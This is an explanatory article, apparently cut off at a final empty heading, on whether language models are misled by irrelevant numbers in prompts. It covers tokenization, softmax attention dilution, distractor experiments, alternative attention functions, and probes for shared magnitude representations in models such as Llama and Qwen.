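# Do language models use every number in a prompt? Irrelevant context, attention dilution and the comparison with people

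## How a language model takes in the numbers in a prompt

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Its context is all the text available to it when it makes each prediction, including the user's question, any accompanying instructions or documents, and what the model has already written. Prompts often contain information that the question does not require. A question about a delivery date may come with order numbers, prices and a phone number, and a school word problem about pens may mention how many cups somebody owns. Researchers use the term "distractor" for content that is not needed for a correct solution.

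One hypothesis is that people select what matters, whereas a model spreads its attention over the whole context, so that irrelevant numbers take attention from the relevant ones and affect the answer. "Attention" here is the technical name of a calculation, and the hypothesis is hard to judge without knowing what that calculation does to a number.

### From digits to tokens

A tokenizer first cuts the text of a prompt into tokens, which are chunks from a fixed vocabulary, and the model looks up a learned list of values, called an embedding, for each one. Model families cut numbers differently. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026), Qwen models and early Llama versions use one token per digit, while newer Llama versions and OpenAI's recent open models have a separate token for every number of one, two or three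 digits and split longer numbers into several tokens. *IGC* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B groups digits in threes from the left, so 4821 becomes 482 followed by 1, and the token 482 stands for 4,820 in that number but for 482 when it appears alone. *Tokenization counts* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did much better at arithmetic when commas forced the groups to start from the right.

A language model can learn the difference between 153 and 154 only from how the two tokens occur in text, because a number token's embedding has no built-in measure of the number's size. Dutulescu and colleagues argue that this evidence is weak, since many numbers appear rarely. Several of the experiments below avoid the problem by using only numbers small enough to fit in one token, so their results may not carry over to a price like 18,450.

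### Scores, weights and the running sum

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. A transformer keeps one vector for each token position. The vector starts as the token's embedding, and each layer adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. Each layer has a set of attention heads, which move information between positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that works on each position separately.

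An attention head gathers information for one position at a time. It compares that position with each position it can draw on (itself and the earlier ones) and produces a score for each. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights:

$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

Here $s_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $a_j$ is its weight, a share between 0 and 1. If a head at the end of a prompt gives the tokens "7", "2" and "4" the scores 3, 1 and 3, and we leave out all other tokens, the weights are about 0.47, 0.06 and 0.47. The weights always sum to one, and in the formula none of them is exactly zero, so every added token takes some share, however small.

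The head then computes a value vector for each token, adds them up in proportion to the weights, passes the sum through another matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head reads from is separate from what it copies. A head that attends to "2" might copy the quantity, or only the fact that the quantity belongs to the cups, so a weight of 0.06 on "2" does not mean that the number makes up six per cent of the answer.

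After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector at the last position into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. A second softmax then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, traced numbers along this route, mainly in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They used activation patching, which involves running the model on one sum, storing the output of one component, then inserting it while the model works on a second sum to see whether the answer changes. At the last token, patching had large effects in the attention in layers 11 to 18 and the MLPs around layer 20. When the two sums had the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18, the effect of patching these MLPs dropped sharply, while the effect of patching attention hardly changed. This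 suggests that attention carries the operands to the end of the prompt and the MLPs compute the result there.

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, found a similar division of labour in GPT-NeoX-20B by converting the residual stream into a provisional next token after every module. The correct sum appeared only in late layers. In 64% of cases, one operand appeared in the earlier readouts without the other, although the model was good at these sums. The model must have represented the missing operand in a form that the method does not detect, so a number's absence from such a readout is poor evidence that the model has dropped it.

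### One head is not the model

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation*, disturbed LLaMA2-7B's 1,024 attention heads one by one and found that fewer than 5% had much effect on simple arithmetic. These heads gave most of their weight to the operands and to words like "plus". Disabling them cut accuracy by around 70%, while disabling heads at random lowered it by about 2% at most. When asked for the total of 12 and 53 bottle caps, the model with these heads disabled began its answer with a 5 instead of a 6. Most of the test sentences contained no superfluous numbers, so the results show that these heads separate numbers from words, but not that they separate relevant numbers from irrelevant ones.

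*The First Drop of Ink* (2026) similarly finds that roughly 1–2% of heads retrieve relevant passages from a long context. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in mathematics, finds no single head that carries the wrong sign. A head that spreads its attention evenly over a prompt may contribute nothing important to the answer, and because heads work in parallel and add their outputs, another head that focuses sharply on the right number can still pass it on.

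High attention to a distractor is also weak evidence that it is causing errors. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that models attend far more to distractors when they answer wrongly than when they answer correctly, but notes that attention to a distractor may also help a model disregard it. Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, found attention heads with opposing effects in Llama-3.3-70B. On problems where the model had used an irrelevant clause, 163 heads that attended to the clause pushed towards the sentence that used it, and 134 pushed against it.

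### Three claims that often run together

People who say that a model "gets distracted by irrelevant numbers" may mean any of three claims, and each can be true without the others. The first, dilution, is that relevant tokens lose attention weight because other tokens take a share. The second, integration, is that every number affects the answer, relevant or not. The third, failed selection, is that the model cannot distinguish relevant numbers from irrelevant ones.

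Attention dilution can be harmless. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) had small models retrieve a four-digit code from surrounding text and measured the attention weight on the sentence that contained it. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, performance barely dropped until that weight had fallen to about 0.35, roughly half its level in a short prompt. A model can also integrate an irrelevant number without any dilution, because one head can bring it in while the heads that fetch the relevant numbers keep all their attention on them.

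Failed selection is a separate problem. A model that cannot tell necessary numbers from unnecessary ones might combine the first two and ignore the third, so that some numbers affect the answer and others do not. Conversely, the activations may mark a number as unnecessary while a later layer uses it anyway. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) looks for this distinction inside the model with probes, simple models trained to read a quantity from a language model's activations. One of its probes tests whether a given quantity is necessary for the answer. Success would show that the distinction is present inside the model, but not that the answer depends on it.

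### What the wrong answers look like

According to Qu and Gomes, a model solves a problem such as "Jack has 7 pens and 2 cups. He gives away 4 pens. How many pens has he?" in four internal stages. It removes the story, plans the operations (a starting amount minus an amount removed), binds 7 and 4 into the plan, and computes 3. *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (2025) earlier proposed a simpler version with two steps, first the operation and then the calculation. Each stage can fail separately, and different failures produce different answers. The right-hand column below gives the same problem with 70 pens, 11 cups and 40 pens given away.

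| What happens | 7 pens, 2 cups, 4 given away | 70 pens, 11 cups, 40 given away |
|---|---|---|
| Selection: only the relevant numbers count | 3 | 30 |
| Integration: the cups join the sum | 5 | 41 |
| Substitution: the cups replace the pens given away | 5 | 59 |
| Copying: the distractor becomes the answer | 2 | 11 |
| General disruption, e.g. adding instead of subtracting | 11 | 110 |

With the small numbers, an answer of 5 could come from 7 + 2 − 4 or 7 − 2. To tell which, an experimenter has to choose numbers that give a different answer for each calculation, or change only the distractor and see whether the wrong answer changes with it. If 11 cups become 15 and the answer goes from 41 to 45, the model has added the number of cups. If the wrong answer stays the same, the extra sentence has probably disrupted the solution without its number being used in the calculation.

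When a model answers with a number copied from the prompt, the cause can be a breakdown in its plan rather than anything special about the number. Qu and Gomes give an example with no distractor, about fog spreading over a city 42 miles wide. Each 3-mile stretch takes 398 minutes, so the correct total is 5,572 minutes. With 297 planning heads disabled, the model worked out the time per mile correctly but never multiplied it by 42, and answered 398.

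### A test for estimates

Questions that ask for an estimate, such as the length of a river, have no such tell-tale sums. The following test is a device introduced here for that case. Write the answer as a weighted combination of the model's prior estimate and each number in the prompt:

$$E = \Big(1-\sum_i w_i\Big)P + \sum_i w_i n_i$$

$E$ is the answer, $P$ the estimate the model gives when the prompt contains no numbers, $n_i$ each number shown, and $w_i$ its weight. Selection means giving every irrelevant number a weight of zero. Suppose a model estimates a river's length as 800 km when the prompt contains no numbers, and as 740 km when the prompt mentions room 200. The room number then has a weight of 0.1, because 0.9 × 800 + 0.1 × 200 = 740. When two prompts differ only in the irrelevant number, its weight is the change in the answer divided by the change in the number. This ratio is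 the anchoring index used in studies of anchoring.

This weight measures a number's effect on the answer and has no fixed relation to attention weight. A head can give a number an attention weight of 0.3 without the answer changing. The formula also assumes that influence grows in proportion to the number, which may not hold for absurdly large numbers. Because a model's answers vary from run to run, a single pair of prompts is weak evidence. Averages can also mislead, since a number that raises some answers and lowers others can have a mean weight of zero.

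### Kinds of distractor

The kind of irrelevant material matters a good deal. Jack's problem could include unrelated text without numbers ("It was raining"), an unrelated number ("Jack lives at number 2"), or a number about the same objects ("2 of the pens are blue"). It could also include a number that may or may not be relevant, such as "2 of the pens belong to his sister". A careful reader might then answer 3 or 1, so a model that answers 1 is not clearly wrong.

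Text without numbers can still draw attention. In *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026), short irrelevant prefixes took between 0.09 and 0.23 of the attention weight in selected heads of four models, though part of this was taken from the marker that opens the sequence rather than from the question. Qu and Gomes compared effects on accuracy, using school problems of matched length. Llama-3.3-70B, reasoning step by step, solved 95.0% of the originals, 94.1% with a number-free filler clause, 89.8% when the filler contained a number, and 78.0% when the same number was in a plausible but irrelevant clause. Accuracy fell in the same order for Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-14B. A number in filler reduced accuracy, but the same number reduced it more than three times as much when the clause around it made it look useful. This is hard to explain if numbers enter the answer merely by being in the prompt, although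 we cannot tell from accuracy alone what the wrong answers contained.

Three views could explain results like these. The first is that irrelevant tokens take attention weight away from relevant ones, so the numbers that matter have less influence on the answer. The second is that a model blends the numbers in its context into a shared internal representation of size, which pulls the answer towards irrelevant numbers. The third is that a model uses a number because its presence in the prompt suggests that it is relevant, a habit that works on the standard textbook problems described in *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025), where a straightforward operation on the given numbers produces the answer.

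## The view that irrelevant text dilutes attention

The argument for dilution is based on attention weights summing to one. A number that receives a large share of the weight in a short prompt can therefore receive a small share in a long one, even if the number and the question are the same.

### How the weight shrinks

Suppose that one token, the target, holds what the answer needs, and that a head's score for it is higher by $m$ than its score for each of $n$ distractors. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by the distractors' exponential leaves the target's weight:

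$$w = \frac{e^m}{e^m + n}$$

Since $e^5$ is about 148, a target that scores 5 higher than each distractor gets about 148 times as much attention as any one of them. Its share of the total is about 94% with ten distractors and 13% with a thousand.

| Number of distractors | Target's weight with a gap of 5 | Gap needed for a weight of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.94 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 6.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 9.1 |

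The last column comes from setting $w$ to 0.9 and solving for $m$, which gives $\ln(9n)$. Each tenfold increase in distractors therefore raises the required gap by $\ln 10$, or about 2.3. Veličković and colleagues argue more generally in *softmax is not enough* (2024) that if a model's scores stay within fixed limits, the weight on any single token must approach zero as the number of tokens grows.

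The formula also shows why long prompts might do little harm. The required gap grows only with the logarithm of the context length, and an attention head with a gap of 10 would still give the target 0.96 of its weight among 1,000 distractors. How much dilution occurs in practice depends on the gaps that trained models produce.

The target's weight also depends on how high each distractor scores. If one distractor that scores as high as the target is added to the 100 easy ones, the target's weight falls from 0.60 to 0.37. It would take 148 more easy distractors to lower the weight as much. With only ten easy distractors, adding the high-scoring one cuts the weight from 0.94 to 0.48, and increasing $m$ can't raise it above 0.5, because that distractor's score rises too. In a problem about pens, a phone number might be an easy distractor and the number of blue pens a hard one.

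### Hard and easy distractors in long contexts

*The First Drop of Ink* tested how much this difference matters. The model had to answer a factual question from one passage that held the answer (the "gold" passage). Other passages, the distractors, filled the rest of a context of fixed length, from about 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. Easy distractors repeated a filler text about green grass and blue sky. Hard distractors were Wikipedia passages on the topic of the question, and a second model checked that they did not contain the answer. In another version, random Wikipedia passages replaced the filler. Every passage had roughly 100 to 150 tokens, and only the proportion of hard distractors changed. The results below are percentages of correct answers at 128,000 tokens, on 200 questions from the Natural Questions collection, with filler as the easy distractors.

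| Share of distractors that are hard | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.0 | 68.0 | 91.5 |
| 1% | 85.5 | 69.0 | 88.0 |
| 10% | 72.5 | 45.5 | 84.5 |
| 100% | 62.0 | 32.5 | 77.5 |

If each hard distractor did equal harm, a tenth of the total loss would come from the first tenth of them. In fact 58% of it did for Llama-3.1-8B, 63% for Qwen2.5-7B and 50% for the much larger Qwen3-Next-80B. (The paper's text gives the 58% to Qwen2.5-7B, but its accuracy tables yield that figure for Llama-3.1-8B.)

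The title's "single drop of ink" is a little misleading, because a tenth of a 128,000-token context is about 100 passages. Ten hard distractors, or 1% of the passages, lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by only 1.5 points, which is within chance variation for 200 questions. At 4,000 tokens, where a tenth is about three passages, its accuracy did not fall (89.0% without hard distractors, 89.5% with them).

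The rows without hard distractors show the effect of the amount of irrelevant text alone. When filler alone lengthened the context from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, accuracy fell from 89.0% to 87.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 84.5% to 68.0% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 76.0% to 55.5% for the small Llama-3.2-1B. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several steps of reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B lost 16.5 points. Adding this much plainly irrelevant text can therefore be almost harmless, but not for every model or task.

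To explain the curve, *The First Drop of Ink* measured scores in the heads of Llama-3.1-8B that retrieve relevant passages. The gold passage scored about 7 to 10 higher than easy distractors, but only 2 to 3 higher than hard ones. On average the two gaps differed by 5.83, and since $e^{5.83}$ is about 340, one hard token adds as much to the bottom of the softmax as 340 easy tokens. With 10% hard distractors, their share of all the distractors' weight is

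$$\frac{0.1 \times 340}{0.1 \times 340 + 0.9 \times 1} = \frac{34}{34.9} \approx 97.4\%$$

The paper prints 0.99 where 0.9 belongs, a slip that leaves its rounded figure of 97% unchanged.

A rough calculation from these gaps shows why most of the damage occurs while hard distractors are still a small share of the total. Suppose there are 1,000 distractor passages, each as long as the gold one. Easy distractors score 8.5 below the gold passage and hard ones 2.5 below. The gold passage has 0.83 of the weight when no distractor is hard, 0.49 when 1% are, 0.11 when 10% are and 0.01 when all are. Raising the share of hard distractors beyond 10% therefore takes away little more weight.

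But accuracy follows this weight only loosely. On these figures, Llama-3.1-8B loses about a third of the total weight at 1% but hardly any accuracy. It still answers 62% of the questions when the gold passage has about a hundredth of the weight. It may know some of those answers without the passage, but a head still seems able to pass on enough information from a small share of the weight.

### Sharpening and filtering

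If lost weight causes the errors, sharpening the softmax should reduce them. Dividing every score by a temperature below 1 sharpens it by widening the gaps between them. At a temperature of 0.9, a gap of 5 becomes 5.6, and a target among 100 easy distractors would have a weight of 0.72 instead of 0.60. *The First Drop of Ink* tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, and accuracy fell at every proportion of hard distractors.

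The paper's explanation is that the model learned all its computations at a temperature of 1, so changing the temperature afterwards disrupts them. This is plausible, since the change presumably also sharpened heads that need to gather information from many places. The test therefore does not refute dilution, but its result contradicts a clear prediction of that view.

A second experiment removed distractors instead. One series began with a context of 131,000 tokens, 80% of it hard distractors and 20% random Wikipedia passages, and removed hard distractors step by step. The other began with the proportions reversed and removed random passages. Accuracy rose by nearly the same amount in both series as the context shrank to 47,000 tokens. It differed only at the last step, to 27,000 tokens, when the first context had almost no hard distractors left and accuracy was higher in that series.

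The simple formula does not easily explain this result. In the second series, the amount of hard material stayed constant at about 26,000 tokens. If random passages score as low as filler, the hard distractors already held nearly all the distractor weight, and removing the random passages should have changed very little. Random passages may compete much more strongly than filler, the material for which the paper measured the gaps, or long contexts may do harm in a way unrelated to shares of attention.

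### One rival among many

The derivation above gave all easy distractors the same score, but real scores vary. Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, argue that the distractor with the highest score matters most. If each distractor independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of scoring high enough to take the weight away from the target, the chance that at least one does so is about 10% with 100 distractors and 63% with 1,000.

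Their theorem turns this into a limit on accuracy. The target's score has a ceiling, and the $N$ distractors' scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $b$ be the score at which one distractor alone pushes the target below the weight that the model needs, and $a_0$ the highest accuracy that the model can reach without that weight. Then

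$$\text{accuracy} \le a_0 + (1 - a_0)\,\big[\Phi(b/\sigma)\big]^N$$

where $\Phi(b/\sigma)$ is the probability that a single distractor stays below $b$. Because that probability is less than one, its $N$th power shrinks towards zero. To prevent this, the target's score has to grow at least as fast as $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln N}$, which is about 3.0 standard deviations for 100 distractors and 3.7 for 1,000. This is a minimum, since many distractors with moderate scores can still take the weight together.

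The theorem assumes that scores are independent and normally distributed. Ghaffari and colleagues checked these assumptions on sentence-level attention in two open models. The scores were clearly not normally distributed in Gemma-3-4B. In Llama-3-8B, the highest distractor values were 93% to 97% of the predicted values, so the prediction was roughly right even though the assumptions do not hold exactly.

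In a behavioural test, Gemma-3-4B had to find a secret code among other sentences, and it made no errors with 400 sentences of ordinary filler. A second test kept the number of distractors at 50 but replaced some with decoys, which had the same wording as the true sentence but a different number. Accuracy fell from 100% to 67% with one decoy, 33% with two and 7% with five, over 15 trials each.

However, if a prompt contains two identically worded sentences with different codes, nobody can tell which code is right. Guessing would score 50% with one decoy, 33% with two and 17% with five, which is close to the model's scores. As described, then, the experiment shows what happens when a question has no single right answer, and it provides little evidence about distraction.

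Two other tests by Ghaffari and colleagues avoid this problem but are small. In one, GPT-4o retrieved a fact correctly in ten out of ten trials with 100 sentences, and in eight out of ten at each of 300, 500 and 1,000 sentences. Every wrong answer was a decoy value from the prompt. In the other, 300 records filled a context of about 20,000 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4 made no errors when the other records were about unrelated objects, but its accuracy was 89% when they followed the same template as the right one, for example by naming other characters' castles. It again made no errors when the characters also shared a surname, although this should have made the records harder to tell apart. With only 36 and 32 valid responses in these last two conditions, the difference may be due to chance. It may also mean that records that look similar to a reader don't necessarily get similar scores from an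 attention head.

### Copies and near-copies

Distractors in a real prompt are rarely independent. An order number may appear five times in an email thread, and several prices may come from the same table. *Beyond Multiplicity Correction* (Park, 2026) analyses how groups of related distractors affect a single softmax and finds that two kinds of repetition have opposite effects.

Adding copies always takes weight from the target, because each copy adds another term to the denominator of the softmax. Doubling the 100 easy distractors in the earlier example lowers the target's weight from 0.60 to 0.43. But if the number of distractors stays the same and their scores rise and fall together, their expected combined weight (on a logarithmic scale) goes down, because there are fewer independent chances of an unusually high score.

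Park proves that dividing each token's weight by the size of its group is not enough to correct for copies when the group's members differ, since the highest-scoring member can still compete with the target. Averaging the scores within each group before applying the softmax removes that member's advantage. In his model, the target needs a signal of at least $\sqrt{2\alpha_1}$ with division and $\sqrt{2\rho\alpha_1}$ with averaging, where $\alpha_1$ describes how fast the number of groups grows and $\rho$ is the correlation within a group. When the correlation is 0.5, the target needs about 71% as much signal with averaging as with division.

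Park also tried these operations on customers' questions to a bank, using similarity scores from a small sentence encoder. With one sentence for each of 77 topics, the relevant sentence received 0.379 of the weight on average. This fell to 0.288 with eight exact copies of the sentence for each of half the irrelevant topics, and to 0.234 with eight different sentences on each of those topics. Averaging raised the 0.234 to 0.440. But when the relevant sentence shared a group with three irrelevant ones, averaging left it with only 0.005. Averaging therefore works only if the relevant sentences have already been separated from the irrelevant ones, which is the task itself.

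All these figures measure attention weights, not the model's answers. Park also altered the scores inside DistilBERT, a small language model, but the effects on its output were slight and inconsistent, and the model barely beat guessing on the task. Park is the paper's only author and discloses that AI tools helped with the proofs and the code.

### Wrong answers and attention to distractors

*Lost in the Noise* tested seven models from 2025 on more realistic tasks, adding distractors to eleven benchmarks of document search, reasoning, alignment and tool use. Gemini-2.5-Pro's average score fell from 77.8 to 70.8 when the prompt also contained a random document, to 62.5 with an unrelated chat history, and to 48.0 (a relative loss of 38%) with a text written to resemble the question. The paper's headline loss of 80% is for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a much smaller model. Much of that loss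 comes from the paper's use of the harmonic mean, which a single very low score drags down. The ordinary mean of the same eleven scores falls by about 45%.

The stronger models' scores fell less in mathematics. On problems from the 2025 AIME, a competition for American school students, Gemini-2.5-Pro's score fell from 87.7% to between 81% and 84% with each kind of distractor. DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 76.0% to about 70% with random material, but to 41.4% with text that resembled the problem.

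In a further analysis, models wrote longer reasoning and got fewer answers right as distractors became more similar to the question. Longer distractors did not lead to longer reasoning, so the extra reasoning was not just a response to more text.

The evidence linking wrong answers to high attention to distractors comes from one model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, answering simple arithmetic questions that contain irrelevant figures. A question about a cat and a dog, for instance, also includes a 46% probability that the animals have particular weights in grams.

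Dilution predicts such a link, but the mistake could also cause the attention. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and what it attends to depends on what it has already written. If it has misread the question and started to calculate with the cat's weight, it has to look back at the sentence about the cat to get the figure. A third possibility is that some questions are more confusing, which leads to both more errors and more rereading. Only an experiment that changes the attention and measures the effect on the answer can separate these possibilities, as later work on "intrusion heads" tries to do.

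### Weight is not influence

The most basic objection to the dilution view is that a token's attention weight does not determine its effect. A distractor with a large weight changes almost nothing if its value vector is close to zero.

Park makes this precise with a bound. If no value vector is longer than $R$ and the target has weight $A$, the head's output differs from the target's value by at most $2R(1-A)$. A weight of 0.9 therefore guarantees an error of no more than $0.2R$. At a weight of 0.13 the bound is $1.74R$, which rules out very little, but the error may still be small if the distractors' vectors are short or cancel out. A high weight is therefore sufficient for retrieval to succeed, but not necessary.

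Transformers seem to regularly give attention weight to tokens that have little influence on the output. Fu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Needs to Focus*, discuss the "attention sink", the large weight that many heads give to the first token of a text regardless of its meaning. They argue that the weights must sum to one even when nothing in the text is relevant to a head, so the surplus goes to a token whose value vector varies little and has little influence. A head that gives 0.8 of its weight to the first token may therefore look badly diluted when it is actually adding little to the output.

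Errors can also arise after a model has attended to the right text. In the test with 300 records by Ghaffari and colleagues, GPT-4.1 cited the right record every time but gave a wrong answer in two of 60 cases when all the records followed the same template. In Liu's experiments with four-digit codes, described above, a model's attention weight on the relevant sentence could fall by about half before its performance suffered.

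### Changing the softmax

If the softmax causes errors with distractors, models with a different attention function should make fewer of them. Several proposed alternatives to the softmax make it possible to test this.

Fu and colleagues propose Elastic-Softmax, which calculates the usual weights, subtracts a small amount from each, and sets any negative result to zero:

$$a_j = \max\Big(0,\ \text{softmax}(s_j) + \frac{\tau}{i}\Big)$$

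Here $i$ is the number of tokens that the head can draw on, and $\tau$ is a value that each head learns, starting at −1. At that starting value, any token with less than an equal share of the weight gets a weight of zero. In the earlier example of a target with a gap of 5 among 1,000 easy distractors, every distractor's weight becomes zero, while the target's falls only from 0.129 to 0.128. This removes the distractors from the sum but does not restore the weight that the target lost to them. Elastic-Softmax should therefore help with large amounts of easy text, but not with a distractor that scores as high as the target, because both then keep equal weights.

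A small model with 340 million parameters that combined Elastic-Softmax with a new treatment of position averaged 48.0% on eight commonsense benchmarks, against 47.3% for a standard transformer. In some settings, nearly 60% of the attention weights were zero. This result shows that a model can do without many of its small weights. The published comparisons do not test whether this makes the model harder to distract, because the benchmarks do not vary the amount of irrelevant text.

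Other designs sharpen attention further. Nakanishi's Scalable-Softmax (2025) multiplies the scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the context's length. The score gap needed to keep attention on the target also grows with that logarithm, so this can stop easy distractors from diluting the target at any length. It cannot separate two tokens with equal scores, because multiplying both by the same factor leaves them equal. The Differential Transformer of Ye, Dong and colleagues (2024) computes two sets of attention weights and subtracts a multiple of one from the other, which removes weight that both sets give to the same irrelevant tokens. An irrelevant token that gets the same weight as the target in both sets will still match it after the subtraction.

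Some evidence comes from a larger model, OpenAI's open gpt-oss-120b. Fu and colleagues describe how the gpt-oss models add a learned term to the denominator of the softmax, so the weights on real tokens can sum to less than one. In *Lost in the Noise*, gpt-oss-120b still lost 30% of its average score when the prompt contained text that resembled the question. That was the smallest loss among the seven models, but they differ in too many ways to credit the extra term. The result does show that letting a head leave some of its weight unassigned does not prevent distraction.

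Models can also improve without any change to the softmax. *Lost in the Noise* trained Qwen3-4B on prompts full of distractors, rewarding it for correct answers and for identifying the useful information as it reasoned. The model's average score with question-like distractors rose from 24.6 to 33.4. Rewarding only correct answers raised it to 31.5, while ordinary training on example answers lowered it to 16.7. Part of the problem therefore comes from how a model has learned to use its context.

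### Amount or similarity

The evidence that any irrelevant text does harm just by being present is much weaker than the evidence that similar text does harm. Llama-3.1-8B was nearly as accurate with 128,000 tokens of filler as with 4,000, and Gemma-3-4B found its code among 400 ordinary sentences. In Qu and Gomes's word problems, plausible clauses did far more harm than filler.

Softmax gives a distractor far more weight than filler when the distractor's score is close to the target's, so a defender of the dilution view can say that dilution explains why distractors do more harm. But in that case the attention head has failed to distinguish the distractor from the target, and the dilution is a result of that failure. This replaces the hypothesis that models spread their attention over everything with a narrower one, that they have trouble ignoring text that looks relevant.

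Dilution also doesn't determine what the wrong answer will be. Suppose an attention head that should retrieve the 7 in "7 pens" gives half its weight to the 2 in "2 cups". Its output is then a mixture of two value vectors, and the softmax doesn't determine whether later layers will treat that mixture as 7, 2, a number in between, or no number at all.

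## The view that models blend numbers into a shared representation of size

On the blending view, a mixture of two numbers would become a size between them in later layers. This would happen if a model represents the sizes of different quantities along the same direction in its activations. A room number of 200 would then lower the represented length of an 800 km river, and so lower the model's estimate.

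A direction here is a set of weights for the entries of an activation vector, and the weighted sum is the vector's position along that direction. Suppose one direction tracks river lengths and another tracks room numbers, with an angle $\theta$ between them. Moving the vector a distance $d$ along the room-number direction changes its position on the river-length direction by $d\cos\theta$, which is zero at 90 degrees, half of $d$ at 60 degrees, and all of $d$ if the directions coincide. This can happen without dilution, since different heads can bring in the two numbers.

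### Editing one fact changes others

The idea comes from an experiment on facts that models had learned in training. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, looked for directions in the models' activations that tracked birth years, populations and other numbers, then pushed the activations along them. Llama 2 13B correctly gives 1902 as the birth year of the philosopher Karl Popper. Pushing harder along one birth-year direction changed the answer to 1929, then 1957 and eventually 2012. A push along a population direction raised the model's figure for the German town of Zittau from 40,000 to 7.5 billion.

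The same edits also changed answers about other properties. Heinzerling and Inui measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if stronger edits always go with larger answers and 0 if there is no such trend. In Llama 2 7B it averaged 0.65 for the property they meant to edit and 0.53 for the others. In the 13B model the figures were 0.85 and 0.58. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the smaller model may use one general range from small to large for many properties, and that the context turns a position on it into a year or a population. But some side effects are correct, because if Popper had been born in 1957, he would also have died later.

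The difference between the two models may also come partly from the method. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, tested 17 models and found that the effect of a push depends heavily on its strength and on the layer. Larger models seemed easier to steer with an uncalibrated push, but the researchers found no significant trend with model size when they scaled the push to each model's activations and chose the layer on separate examples. Heinzerling and Inui scaled their edits to the range of the activations, but chose the layer with a coarse search on a single property.

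### Probes trained on one quantity and tested on another

Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models*, examined the idea that different quantities share a representation of size. They measured how much of the overlap remains after accounting for real-world correlations, and put numbers in the prompt instead of editing activations. They tested Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (3 and 32 billion).

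Both studies used probes based on partial least squares. An activation vector has thousands of entries, so with only 1,000 examples an ordinary regression could fit the answers by chance. Partial least squares finds a few weighted sums of the entries that vary closely with the known answers, then predicts the answer from those sums alone.

Takagi and colleagues trained a probe for each attribute on 1,000 people or places, using activations from questions such as "What is the area of Texas?" They then applied the area probe to questions about population, to see whether its output ranked places by population. They did this for every pair of attributes, on 402 people and 777 places.

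The probe for the year people started work ranked them by birth year more accurately than the birth-year probe did. For places, some correlations between area, population and latitude were stronger in the probes than in the real data. Takagi and colleagues conclude that the models exaggerate real correlations.

The result for people is less surprising because birth year and start of work have a rank correlation of 0.98 in Wikidata, the public database that supplied the facts. A probe for one is therefore almost certain to work for the other. Area and population are a better test, since their correlation is only 0.57. Sharing was also far from general, as the correlations in Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.25 over all pairs of different attributes, compared with 0.82 when a probe was tested on its own attribute.

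Much of the overlap was present even when the prompt contained only a name, such as "Texas", and no question. The two averages were then 0.21 and 0.74. This suggests that the probes mostly pick up what the model has learned about Texas, which is different from mixing two numbers in a prompt.

### Removing the real-world correlation

A partial rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree once a third has been allowed for. For a probe's output $x$, population $y$ and area $z$, it is

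$$r_{xy\mid z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

Suppose an area probe's output correlates at 0.8 with area and 0.7 with population. Area and population correlate at 0.57, so if the output reflected only area, its correlation with population would be only about 0.46. The partial correlation between the output and population, controlling for area, is about 0.5, so the probe must be picking up something about population that area doesn't explain.

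Takagi and colleagues calculated this layer by layer. The table gives their approximate results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Probe trained on | Correlation with its own attribute, allowing for the other | Correlation with the other attribute, allowing for its own |
|---|---|---|
| Population | above 0.7 | below 0.3 (area) |
| Area | below 0.6 | above 0.4 (population) |
| Birth year | above 0.3 | below 0.2 (start of work) |
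| Start of work | below 0.2 | above 0.4 (birth year) |

The area probe picks up a lot about population, but the population probe picks up much less about area. A single shared scale of size should produce overlap in both directions. Takagi and colleagues suggest instead that models store well-known facts more strongly, and that related facts get mixed into the less familiar ones. For example, a model that hasn't stored the year somebody started work may rely on their birth year, which is a sensible estimate rather than a confusion between numbers.

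The method can control for only one other attribute at a time, so a third factor, such as how famous a place is, could still explain the link between area and population. Takagi and colleagues also acknowledge that they found no single subspace (a small set of directions) that represents size for every kind of quantity. The overlap did not change consistently with model size either. With the probe settings that gave the strongest correlations for each pair of attributes, the overlap was greater in the larger Llama model but smaller in the larger Qwen model.

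### Example answers in the prompt

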